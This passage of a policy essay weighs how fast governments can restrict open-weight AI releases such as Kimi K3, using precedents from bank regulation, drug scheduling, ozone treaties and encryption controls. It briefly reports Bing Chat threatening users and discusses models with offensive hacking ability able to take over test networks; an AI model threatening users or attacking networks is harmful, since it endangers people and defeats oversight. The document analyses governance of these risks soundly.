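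Ordinary rulemaking is far slower. The Commerce Department asked for comments on Chinese software in internet-connected cars in March 2024, proposed a rule in September, and finished it in January 2025. The rule took effect that March, just over a year after the request for comments. It rests on supply-chain powers like those behind the 2025 draft on Chinese open models, so it is a fair guide to how long that draft would have taken. BIS's reporting system for AI developers took longer, and was still unfinished almost 15 months after President Biden ordered it.

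Congress can move quickly when both parties want something. On 5 March 2024, members introduced a bill to force a sale of TikTok, and the president signed a version of it 50 days later. But the law gave TikTok's owner another 270 days to sell, so the ban could not apply until about ten and a half months after the bill was introduced. New York's RAISE Act will take effect about a year after the governor signed it. If the SAFE AI Act became law, most of its measures would start 18 months later.

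### A warning of four to seven months

These times look less hopeless if governments start responding earlier. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones, on 7 April 2026. Kimi K3, which could occasionally complete it too, became downloadable 111 days later, so governments that treated Mythos Preview as their warning had that long, instead of eleven days, to respond to that one ability.

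Suppose a closed model with a dangerous new ability is released on 1 January. If open-weight models lag by AISI's figure of four to seven months, one would match the closed model between 1 May and 1 August, 120 to 212 days later. If officials spend 30 days testing the closed model and 30 deciding what to do, they have 60 to 152 days left to put an instrument into effect.

| Instrument | Time to take effect | 4 days left (Kimi K3) | 60 days left | 152 days left |
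|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to one American company | Hours | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Interim rule, already drafted, with early effect | Up to two weeks | Only if it applies at once | Fits | Fits |
| Interim rule with a four-month transition | About 120 days | Too slow | Too slow | Fits if already drafted |
| Ordinary rulemaking | About a year | Too slow | Too slow | Too slow |
| New statute with a transition period | Ten months or more | Too slow | Too slow | Too slow |

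The result depends heavily on how long testing takes. If it takes 89 days, the interval between GPT-6 Astra's unveiling and AISI's report, one day is left at the short end of the range and 93 days at the long end. Testing could use up most of a four-month warning before anyone started on the legal work.

BIS also cannot send a letter until it knows which developer to address, and in January nobody knows which developer will match the closed model or whether BIS will be able to write to it. An interim rule covers every American developer, so it is a better use of the early months. A letter is the fallback if a company announces a release before the rule is ready. Ordinary rulemaking is too slow for the model that prompted it, but it may be in time for the next one if the rule covers an ability rather than a particular model.

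None of these instruments stops a Chinese developer from uploading weights, however much warning a government has. For foreign models, the extra months are mainly useful for defence and diplomacy.

### How fast published weights spread

The audience for a major release gathers before the files are uploaded. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026), the page announcing the release, listed 230 people waiting for it with nearly two days left on the countdown. *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区，登顶“抱抱脸”平台趋势榜榜首* (李, 2026) reports that almost 3,700 were waiting half an hour before the upload.

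Alibaba's cloud division and the hosting firms Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks also announced support for the model on the first day, and Huawei announced that its chips could run it. Cailian Press (财联社) reports that the coding tools Cursor and Devin had added it. By the first evening, a government that wanted to cut off access would have had to deal with businesses in several countries as well as Hugging Face.

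The original files took up 1.56 terabytes, by Willison's count in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), and volunteers started shrinking them immediately. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, by the Hugging Face user GrEarl, describes storing most of the weights at about two and a half bits each, which cut the model to 60% of its size. GrEarl's first attempt would not load. The corrected version appeared on 28 July, and the main run took 38.5 minutes on rented chips and cost about $8. GrEarl did not own enough hardware to run the result, but a stranger loaded it the same day on an Amazon server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, where it answered questions and called tools. This all happened within about 33 hours of the upload.

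By 19 August another user, qtum, had gone further with *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, a 503-gibibyte version about a third the size of the original. It was made partly by removing 64 of the model's 896 "experts" (blocks of weights that the model uses selectively). It ran on one server with eight older H100 chips, which many cloud companies rent out.

Such heavy compression usually makes a model less capable. GrEarl measured how much the compressed weights differed from the originals but ran no standard benchmarks, so it is unclear how much of Kimi K3's hacking skill remained. The model is also still poorly suited to ordinary computers. In a discussion on Unsloth's *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, another set of compressed files, one person reported getting just over one token a second from a second-hand server bought on eBay. At that speed, the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for each attack on The Last Ones would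 take about three years, although a model reads text faster than it writes it.

Download counts show a slower process that continues for months. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open models and recorded cumulative downloads at fixed intervals after release:

| Model | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days | First week as share of 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 429,000 | 2.7 million | 10.3 million | 4% |
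| GLM-5 | 362,000 | 4.4 million | 8.1 million | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100,000 | 1.4 million | 10.4 million | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25,000 | 114,000 | 648,000 | 4% |

These download counts include repeated automated requests and leave out other platforms, but they still differ widely between models. DeepSeek V3.2 had fewer downloads in three months than gpt-oss-120b had in two weeks.

### What late action can still achieve

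At most 5% of the downloads in the first three months came in the first week. A takedown on the eighth day would therefore come before nearly all of them, and would stop many people who had no strong reason to look for the model elsewhere. But it would not contain the model, because even the 25,000 early downloads of DeepSeek V3.2 are far more than anyone could trace, and a determined attacker is likely to be among the first to download it.

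Removing the original page also leaves modified copies online. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and that individuals and small groups who compress and redistribute models now influence much of what ordinary users can run. A removal order would have to cover their uploads too, and someone would have to keep searching for new ones.

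Hosting companies are a more promising target. Lambert and Brand found that within about a month of its release, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash accounted for 27% of the open-model text processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hosted models. Its downloads did not surge comparably. An order to a few large hosts could cut off many users of hosted models within a day, though they would mostly be amateurs.

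Once a model's weights have been released, governments can do more by strengthening defenses than by trying to restrict the model. Testers with the weights can find out which software flaws the model exploits best and tell the software's makers. Governments can also use the findings to set terms for the developer's next model while they can still block it.

### Which preparations save the most time

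A standing power saves by far the most time, because it cuts enforcement from roughly a year to a day. No improvement in testing can make up for the lack of one. The most useful form is a power to order a short hold, because a hold delays the release as well as speeding up the response. If an American developer had followed Moonshot's timetable and BIS had ordered a 30-day hold on Friday 24 July, the weights could not have come out before 23 August. A review that took 18 days, as the Anthropic dispute did, would have ended on 11 August, leaving twelve days for a court hearing.

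Officials can also prepare the decision in advance. They can draft the order with blanks for the company, the model and the test result, get a legal opinion on whether the upload needs a licence, and name someone who can sign it at a weekend. These steps might save a week or two, which is more time than was available after the Kimi K3 assessment. But a draft helps only if someone will issue it, and the Commerce Department's draft rule on Chinese open models had been in circulation for about a year when Kimi K3 arrived.

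Having tests ready matters less for hacking, because those tests are already fairly quick, but it would still have helped in July. If AISI and CAISI had finished in two days instead of seven, officials would have had the whole working week of 20 July to decide. Finishing that quickly would have required hardware on standby, automated scoring, and an agreement with Moonshot on access.

For a government that already has the power to act, testing is the slowest part of responding to biological risks. The laboratory work takes weeks, which is too long for an eleven-day warning. Testers could do that work on closed models beforehand and identify a set of quick questions whose scores track the laboratory results. They would then need only those questions to test a new open-weight model. The questions would be less reliable than laboratory work, which is acceptable for triggering a 30-day hold but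 probably not for a permanent ban.

A faster system will make more mistakes. An automatic expiry date on each hold limits the damage from a mistake, and it reduces safety only slightly if officials can extend the hold in court.

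## Earlier regimes that monitored first and restricted later

Since 1984, US drug officials have had an emergency power with an expiry date, and since 1991, bank regulators have had to act at fixed thresholds. The countries in the Montreal Protocol have tightened their limits on ozone-destroying chemicals as the science developed. In contrast, the US government restricted encryption exports first and relaxed the rules later, which shows how a threshold becomes outdated.

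### Bank capital

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold everything and paid its debts. Losses use up capital first, so a bank with very little may soon be unable to repay its depositors. The government insures most deposits, and its insurance fund has to cover the shortfall if regulators close a failing bank too late.

*Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor, examined 72 cases and found that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 of them. The regulators had wide discretion and preferred to cooperate with troubled banks. In December 1991 Congress took away much of that discretion with a system called prompt corrective action.

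During the 2008 crisis, a bank was undercapitalised if its capital fell below 4% of its assets, significantly undercapitalised below 3%, and critically undercapitalised at 2% on a stricter measure. Regulators also used ratios that gave riskier assets more weight. Under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, an undercapitalised bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan for rebuilding its capital, and it faces limits on growth. If it becomes significantly undercapitalised, regulators must take at least one step from a list that includes making the bank sell shares or dismiss its managers. If it becomes critically undercapitalised, regulators have 90 days to put it into receivership or explain in writing why another action would work better. That decision lapses after another 90 days unless regulators justify it again.

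The results were poor. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted 569 banks that fell below the thresholds between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. At the end of the period, only 30 were still open, adequately capitalized and off the list of problem banks. Losses as a share of assets were about the same as at banks that failed without ever falling below a threshold.

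Regulators had mostly followed the rules. *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, found that they closed critically undercapitalised banks promptly and that the system limited their freedom to give weak banks more time. The main problem was that the system relied on capital, which falls only after loans have gone bad and the bank has recorded the losses. The severity of the crisis made this problem worse. GAO had called capital a lagging indicator in its 1991 report, before Congress built the system around it.

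Earlier signs were available. More than 80% of the banks that failed had been on a regulator's watch list, for more than a year on average. GAO found that poor loans and a shortage of ready cash also helped predict failure. But the law required regulators to act only on the late signal. Another section let them act on bad management or risky lending, and most rarely used it.

The regulators raised the capital thresholds in 2013 and considered other triggers, but GAO reports that they had added none by June 2015. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed, at an estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund of $22.5 billion. GAO found that both had strong capital in 2022, but other warning signs had been visible for years. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198% and Signature's by 134% between 2019 and 2021, compared with 33%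 for similar banks. The Federal Reserve started an informal enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later.

Federal Reserve officials told GAO that more specific criteria would limit examiners' discretion in responding to new risks. This is a reasonable concern, but examiners had that discretion in 2022 and it did not lead to timely action. GAO asked Congress to require action on signs other than capital, but Congress had not done so by February 2026.

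Recorded misuse of open weights, like a fall in bank capital, is good evidence of a problem but comes late. A government that required action only after recorded harm would repeat the mistake of the 1991 US banking law, which tied mandatory action to capital levels. Tests on closed models are a better trigger.

The analogy is weak in other ways. Regulators know every insured bank, receive its accounts each quarter and can close it, and the deposit insurance fund can then repay insured depositors. Closing an AI developer would not remove a model it had already published. Regulators also measure capital in an agreed unit, whereas testers still disagree about how to measure a model's ability to help an attacker.

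### New drugs

Before permanently controlling a new drug, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) must normally get a scientific evaluation from the health department and go through formal rulemaking. An emergency provision of the Controlled Substances Act lets it issue a temporary order sooner to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The DEA must give 30 days' notice, but it only has to consider the pattern of abuse, the scale of abuse and the risk to public health. The order puts the drug in Schedule I, the strictest category, for two years, and the DEA can extend it for a third year while permanent proceedings continue. The Act bars direct court review of the order, but the Supreme Court held in *Touby v. United States* (1991) that defendants can challenge it when they are prosecuted.

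The power was fast enough for a single drug but not for a series of substitutes. Chemists can alter fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, to produce related drugs that are not on any list. The DEA said in a Federal Register notice (2017) that it had issued six emergency orders covering nine such substances since 2015. After each order, manufacturers abroad changed the molecule again. Deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone doubled, from 9,945 in the year ending January 2016 to 20,145 in the following year.

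The DEA responded by controlling the whole class. Its order of 6 February 2018, 39 days after the notice, covered any substance not already listed that differed from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of chemical change. This included thousands of substances, many of which nobody had yet sold.

GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) found that police and other agencies then encountered fewer of the variants that the DEA had not listed individually, but it did not establish why. Fentanyl-related deaths kept rising, as an opening statement at a U.S. House of Representatives (2021) hearing noted. That rise doesn't show that the class order failed at its narrower task of curbing those variants, because traffickers could still sell ordinary fentanyl. In fiscal year 2024, 3,639 people received federal sentences for trafficking fentanyl and 348 for trafficking its analogues, according to Congressional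 Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)*.

The DEA's temporary order on fentanyl-related substances lasted more than seven years. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) explains that the effects of many of the substances were unknown. This seems to have kept the DEA from listing the whole class permanently by regulation. Congress extended the order several times and made it permanent in July 2025. The class may include inactive substances, and it leaves out dangerous opioids with a different structure. The new law has no fast way to remove a substance that turns out to be harmless, although the administration had proposed one in 2021.

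An export-control letter to one AI developer has the same weakness as a DEA order against one molecule, because another developer can release an equivalent model. A rule covering every model with a specified ability is closer to an order against a whole class of molecules. But the DEA can tell from a molecule's structure whether it belongs to the class, while officials have to test a model to find out what it can do.

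Drug control can also work when it starts after the first deaths, because traffickers have to make and deliver more of the drug for each new group of users, so a late order can still prevent later deaths. By contrast, a single upload of a model's weights can supply everyone.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. The original treaty required developed countries only to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s.

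The Montreal Protocol requires expert panels to review the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes at least every four years. The member countries then decide whether to tighten the limits, with no numerical threshold that triggers action. They try to reach consensus, but as a last resort a two-thirds majority can decide if it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. Such an "adjustment" binds every member without fresh ratification, normally six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

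In June 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol met in London and agreed on an adjustment to end CFC use in developed countries by 2000. It took effect in March 1991. An amendment from the same meeting, which added other chemicals, took effect 17 months later, in August 1992. In November 1992 members brought the CFC deadline forward to 1996. The scientific assessment published in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

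Countries could tighten the limits so quickly in part because industry was developing substitutes, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for them. Scientists could also check compliance without relying on what governments reported. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They used later measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

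A similar arrangement could let governments update a capability threshold after each scientific review without passing a new law or treaty. But air sampling cannot detect copies of a model, and a developer whose business depends on publishing weights has no obvious alternative to publishing them.

CFCs resemble open weights in that nobody can recall either once it is released, and some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for about a century. But CFC damage comes from millions of separate releases, so restricting them partway through still prevents much of the damage. A restriction that arrives after a single dangerous model is public prevents far less.

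### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. US intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so for decades the State Department treated most encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. The main indicator was key length. From 1992 companies could easily export some mass-market software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible keys.

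That threshold became outdated, and exporters who followed the limits were selling foreigners weak encryption. In January 1997 a student at Berkeley used about 250 computers to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities, so the same machines would have needed about 26 years. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000.

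Strong encryption spread despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in the United States in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. American companies were losing sales, and the controls were becoming less effective.

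The US government eased its encryption export controls in stages. It moved control of most commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department in 1996 and relaxed the limits on 56-bit products in 1998. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length after a one-time review. It had taken about eight years to relax the 40-bit limit this far.

Two court cases added to the pressure. In one, Daniel Bernstein won in the district court over his encryption source code, then won again before a federal appeals panel in May 1999. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion over licences, with no firm deadline and no adequate court review. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. A judge dismissed the case in 2003 after officials said they would not enforce the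 remaining rules against him.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter containing the code but might need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form. He lost in the district court in 1998. In April 2000 an appeals court reversed that decision, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful. Neither case produced a final ruling on how far the government can restrict published code.

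The 2000 rules let people post encryption source code freely if they emailed the government a copy or a web address by the time they posted it. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped this requirement for code that uses standard methods. The notice helped officials keep track of what was public, but it gave them no time to examine the code before it was posted. California's transparency report for AI models also gives officials no time to examine a model before its release.

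Restrictions on weights might last longer than those on encryption did. A skilled programmer could write a strong encryption program from a published description, while a frontier model takes costly hardware and a large team to train. Comparable foreign models would still undermine restrictions on weights, as foreign encryption products undermined those on encryption.

### What made action follow from the evidence

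| Regime | Indicator and threshold | Who decides | Speed | What late action can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Capital ratios with fixed cut-offs | Bank regulators, with limited discretion | 45 days for a plan; 90 for receivership or a documented alternative | Further losses to the insurance fund |
| Temporary drug control | Signs of abuse; "imminent hazard", with no number | The DEA | At least 30 days after notice | Harm from later batches |
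| Montreal Protocol | Regular scientific assessments; no number | Member countries | About eight months for the 1990 adjustment | Damage from later emissions |
| Encryption controls | Key length; 40 bits, then 56 | State Department, later Commerce | Licence needed before export; about eight years to relax | Little, once strong code is public |

Rules fixed in advance did the most to make officials act. Bank regulators took the mandatory steps even in a crisis, but often left their optional powers unused. But the rules could not make up for an indicator that showed trouble too late. An AI law that required a 30-day hold on release whenever a model passed a stated test would likewise push officials to act, provided that they ran the test before the weights were published.

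The Montreal Protocol shows that a monitoring regime doesn't need a fixed numerical threshold for imposing restrictions. Its members reviewed the evidence every four years and could change the limits quickly. Four years would be far too long for AI, since open-weight models can match a closed one within months.

Temporary powers made restrictions easier to start, but expiry dates did little to end them. Congress kept renewing the fentanyl order while the effects of many of the substances it covered remained unknown. A hold on releasing model weights needs a deadline for new tests as well as an expiry date, because otherwise officials could keep extending it based on the original evidence.

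The most important consideration for open weights is whether a release can be reversed. Regulators of banks, drugs and CFCs could act late and still prevent much of the remaining harm. Encryption is the closest match to open weights, because one upload could put a program permanently out of the government's control. The fentanyl class order is the best precedent for restricting something before its release, since it covered drugs that nobody had yet sold. The DEA justified the order by arguing that substances with similar structures were likely to have similar effects. To restrict an unpublished model on comparable grounds, officials would need evidence that its test results predict what people could do with its weights.

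## Whether governments would act when a threshold is crossed

Officials might decide not to restrict a model even when they have good evidence about it. By December 2026, more than two years after NTIA's report, neither the United States nor the EU was publicly known to have stopped a developer from publishing weights. Perhaps no model has been dangerous enough yet, or perhaps governments that choose to monitor first tend never to restrict.

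### Thresholds that nobody has written

NTIA left the thresholds for others to set, and an agency could follow all of its advice without ever restricting anything. When an indicator reaches its threshold, the government "should consider" intervening. Restrictions on weights "should require significant evidence of risk". The grid in the worked example lists options that an agency "may or may not decide to recommend".

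Tse and colleagues observed in November 2026 that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. They propose suspending the release of any model that crosses a "red line", but recommend setting that line through an overall judgement of what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people will run it and how much harm society can absorb. Two careful people could therefore disagree about whether the same model has crossed it.

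The White House's voluntary review has a similar gap. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports that people briefed on the review in August said it had no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of a national security risk. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies at the time that they might extend the review to open-weight models. The officials did not say what would lead them to do so.

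Unwritten thresholds let officials adapt to new evidence and prevent developers from training a model to score just below the limit. But if nobody can show that a model has crossed a threshold, officials never have to explain why they did nothing.

### Waiting for proof of harm

Another obstacle is the demand for evidence that harm has already happened. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several versions of this demand. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 partly because he wanted policy to rest on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado argued for keeping existing rules until people understood AI's marginal risks. Seventeen researchers wrote that any "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence for the risks behind it.

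Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of evidence makes the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Industries facing regulation have also called for more research to gain time. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

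They also warn against reading too much into a clean record. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. If each flight had the same chance q of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would be (1 − q)⁹. That stays above 5% until q reaches about 28%, so nine good flights were weak evidence of safety. By the same calculation, forty open-weight releases without a catastrophe would still be compatible with a risk as high as about 7% per release. The actual risk is even less certain, because each new model can do more than the ones that produced the clean record.

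But the tobacco comparison can be misleading. Cigarettes were killing large numbers of people while the industry asked for more proof, whereas evidence of catastrophic harm from open weights might be thin because there has been little harm. The tobacco companies' demands for proof don't make it wrong to ask for evidence about open weights.

Governments would do better to accept more kinds of evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends counting modeling, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, as well as observed harm. Governments could then justify restricting an AI model that repeatedly took over a realistic test network before any criminal had used it. Officials can also require less proof to demand information than to ban a release. Casper and colleagues list 15 regulatory goals that would mainly help governments find and study risks, and they found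 that the United States, the EU, China and four other countries all had substantial room to do more.

### Small steps from a moving baseline

Even a government with a written threshold and good tests could fail to act if it measured each model only against the open-weight models already available. Suppose the best of these scores 50 on a test of some dangerous skill. The government will act if a new release beats the best existing open-weight model by at least 10 points. Five releases follow, each 4 points better than the last:

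| Release | Score | Rise over the best open model so far | Rise over the original 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 58 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 62 | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth | 66 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 70 | 4 | 20 |

Scores rise by 20 points and the government never acts. If it had measured from the original score of 50, it would have acted at the third release. A developer could also exploit the rule by splitting a 12-point advance across three releases.

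It is still correct to judge a restriction by the harm it would prevent, since blocking the fourth release would not undo the first three. The mistake is the 10-point minimum, which treats every smaller increase as zero. If each release did 4 units of harm and 3 units of good, society would be 5 units worse off after five releases, even though each one complied with the rules. Harm may also rise unevenly with the score. If novices start to succeed at a score of 65, the fourth release would do far more harm than the others, although it adds the same 4 points.

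OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss in August 2025 show how this could happen. One test covered troubleshooting and the practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that two Chinese open-weight models did about as well. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Comparing the open-weight models with each other would have given little reason to withhold any of them, even though comparing them with the experts would have given a reason to examine them all more closely.

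A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness. Once models have passed it, every later release of similar ability will pass it too, including those that add no risk. The government could use the baseline to decide when to start a review, and marginal risk to decide what to do. Reviewers might conclude that blocking the third release would achieve little, but that hospitals need better defences before the fourth.

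### Dependence and foreign releases

The longer a government waits, the more people rely on open weights. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of the text passing through the routing service OpenRouter in late 2024, but accounted for roughly 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Singapore's national model is built on Alibaba's Qwen. On 2 December 2026, the Business Software Alliance urged American lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

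Dependence on open-weight models raises C, the loss from a needless restriction. If the loss from a missed danger is nine times as large, restriction makes sense when the probability of serious harm is above 10%. If C doubles and the loss from a missed danger stays the same, that threshold rises to 2C / (2C + 9C), or about 18%. A model with a 15% chance of causing serious harm would then no longer be restricted.

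That change would be reasonable if C had really doubled, but most businesses would lose only an upgrade. Their dependence therefore does more to make a restriction politically difficult than to weaken the case for it. These businesses know who they are and have trade groups, while the people whom a restriction would save from an attack don't know that they would have been victims.

Foreign releases create a different difficulty. The day after the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as free of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the market's reply. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the letter, so the letter could have affected only the timing of the release and the advertising. But it did give foreign customers a reason to take that advertising seriously.

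NTIA's test makes American restrictions unlikely while the most capable open-weight models are Chinese, because an American model adds little risk if anyone can already download a more capable Chinese one.

The argument would fail if an American developer were about to publish something that no foreign developer had. It also assumes that China will keep publishing. Webster points out that Xi Jinping followed his praise of openness in a July 2026 speech with a point about security and control, and that Chinese regulations emphasize the two equally. If American officials assumed that someone abroad would soon publish any given capability, they might allow a release that nobody else was going to make.

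### When the promise falls due

Economists call a promise "time inconsistent" when its maker has reason to make it now and break it later. For example, a government might announce that it will never pay to protect houses on a flood plain, hoping that nobody builds there. If people build anyway, putting up a flood wall will be cheaper and more popular than letting the houses flood. Builders can foresee this, so they ignore the announcement.

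A promise to restrict dangerous weights has the same flaw. Officials give up nothing by making it, and it works best if developers believe it and plan their models accordingly. But when a model crosses the threshold, its developer has already paid for the training and businesses are waiting to download it. Keeping the promise might prevent an attack, but that attack might never have happened anyway, and a government that gives in can say that it will be stricter next time.

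Whether a government acts also seems to depend heavily on which officials are serving at the time. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials who feared stifling innovation blocked all four measures against Chinese models that the administration considered in 2025. Some of those officials, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, later left, and support for a ban grew again. These proposals were partly about competition with China, so they are an imperfect test of what officials would do about a dangerous capability.

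### The letter, the reply and the lobbying

The political dispute over restricting open models became public in July 2026, after Kimi K3 launched. One anonymous source close to the administration, who named no company, told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies proposed a ban on open-source models every three to five months. David Sacks, the White House's outside AI adviser, publicly made a similar accusation, writing that the leading closed labs wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

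An open letter against restrictions appeared on 24 July. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories. A later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. They accept that nobody can recall published weights, and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

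Many signatories have money at stake because they sell chips, host models or build products on them. That doesn't make their arguments wrong. However, the letter never explains when a restriction would stop being premature. If "demonstrated harms" means harm to actual victims, a government that followed this advice could only restrict models released after the one that caused the harm.

Anthropic did not sign. Three days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not prevent misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against the large-scale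 copying of American models, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Amodei also disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants tests before release to settle such questions. Anthropic would benefit from strict testing of open-weight models, because it sells closed ones, but the same rule would apply to its own products.

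The two sides are closer than they appeared in the dispute. Both oppose a general ban, and the letter supports rigorous evaluation. They disagree about whether a bad test result alone should stop a release. A broad ban therefore has few public supporters in the industry, but a narrow restriction based on test results might face less opposition.

### Evidence that governments can act

The June order is the best reason to doubt that governments will always hesitate. Commerce took two of the world's most capable models off the market within hours, without waiting for anyone to be harmed. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes how an administration that had promised to free AI from government constraints was already preparing by May to act as a gatekeeper for new models. Anthropic's Mythos had demonstrated a skill at finding software flaws that helped move officials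 who had opposed regulation on principle.

But those were closed models from an American company, and officials could reverse the decision, as they did after 18 days. Blocking an open-weight release means opposing hundreds of organisations that want the files. In August the same administration left open-weight models out of its review. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

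Tests can also reduce risk without a government order, because developers respond to the results. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, the company let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Moonshot removed hacking data before training Kimi K3.1 Pro. These steps delayed public access or lowered a test score, but both Chinese companies still published their weights. A developer under more commercial pressure could skip such steps.

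Inaction may also be the right decision, as it probably was when Kimi K3 scored well behind the leading closed models in tests. If no model is dangerous enough to restrict, a monitoring policy that restricts nothing is working as intended. But outsiders can't distinguish it from a policy that has failed unless the government has said beforehand what result would make it act.

### Action without a published standard

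Governments can also fail by acting without a stated standard. Rozenshtein describes the June order as a "standardless export letter" based on disputed technical facts and personal conflicts. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, which was fighting that decision in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking capabilities.

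The charge of favouritism weakened somewhat when, as Graylin and Rosenwasser report, the administration extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But the rule was unwritten, so other companies still couldn't know what it was. Investors and executives told Axios they wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions about access (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

Restricting models arbitrarily can make it harder to impose justified restrictions later. If companies believe that officials restrict models to punish their developers, they will dismiss the next warning as political, even if the test results are sound. Foreign customers will also have more reason to switch to open weights, which no government can turn off. That increases the dependence on open weights that makes officials hesitate to restrict them.

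Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Amodei had asked for something similar days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with safeguards against political favouritism.

### Ways to make the promise hold

Publishing the thresholds would help with both kinds of failure, even if the test questions stayed secret. Outsiders could see when a model had crossed a threshold, and officials would find it harder to invent one for a company they disliked. Representative Lori Trahan argues that oversight should sit in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

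A threshold has no effect if officials can quietly ignore it. The law could require them to respond publicly within, say, 14 days of a crossing, stating what they will do and why, with secret details in a separate annex. They could still choose to do nothing, but a named official would have to take responsibility for that decision before anyone knew how it would turn out, which most officials would rather avoid. If a developer has announced a release, the deadline has to fall before the weights are uploaded.

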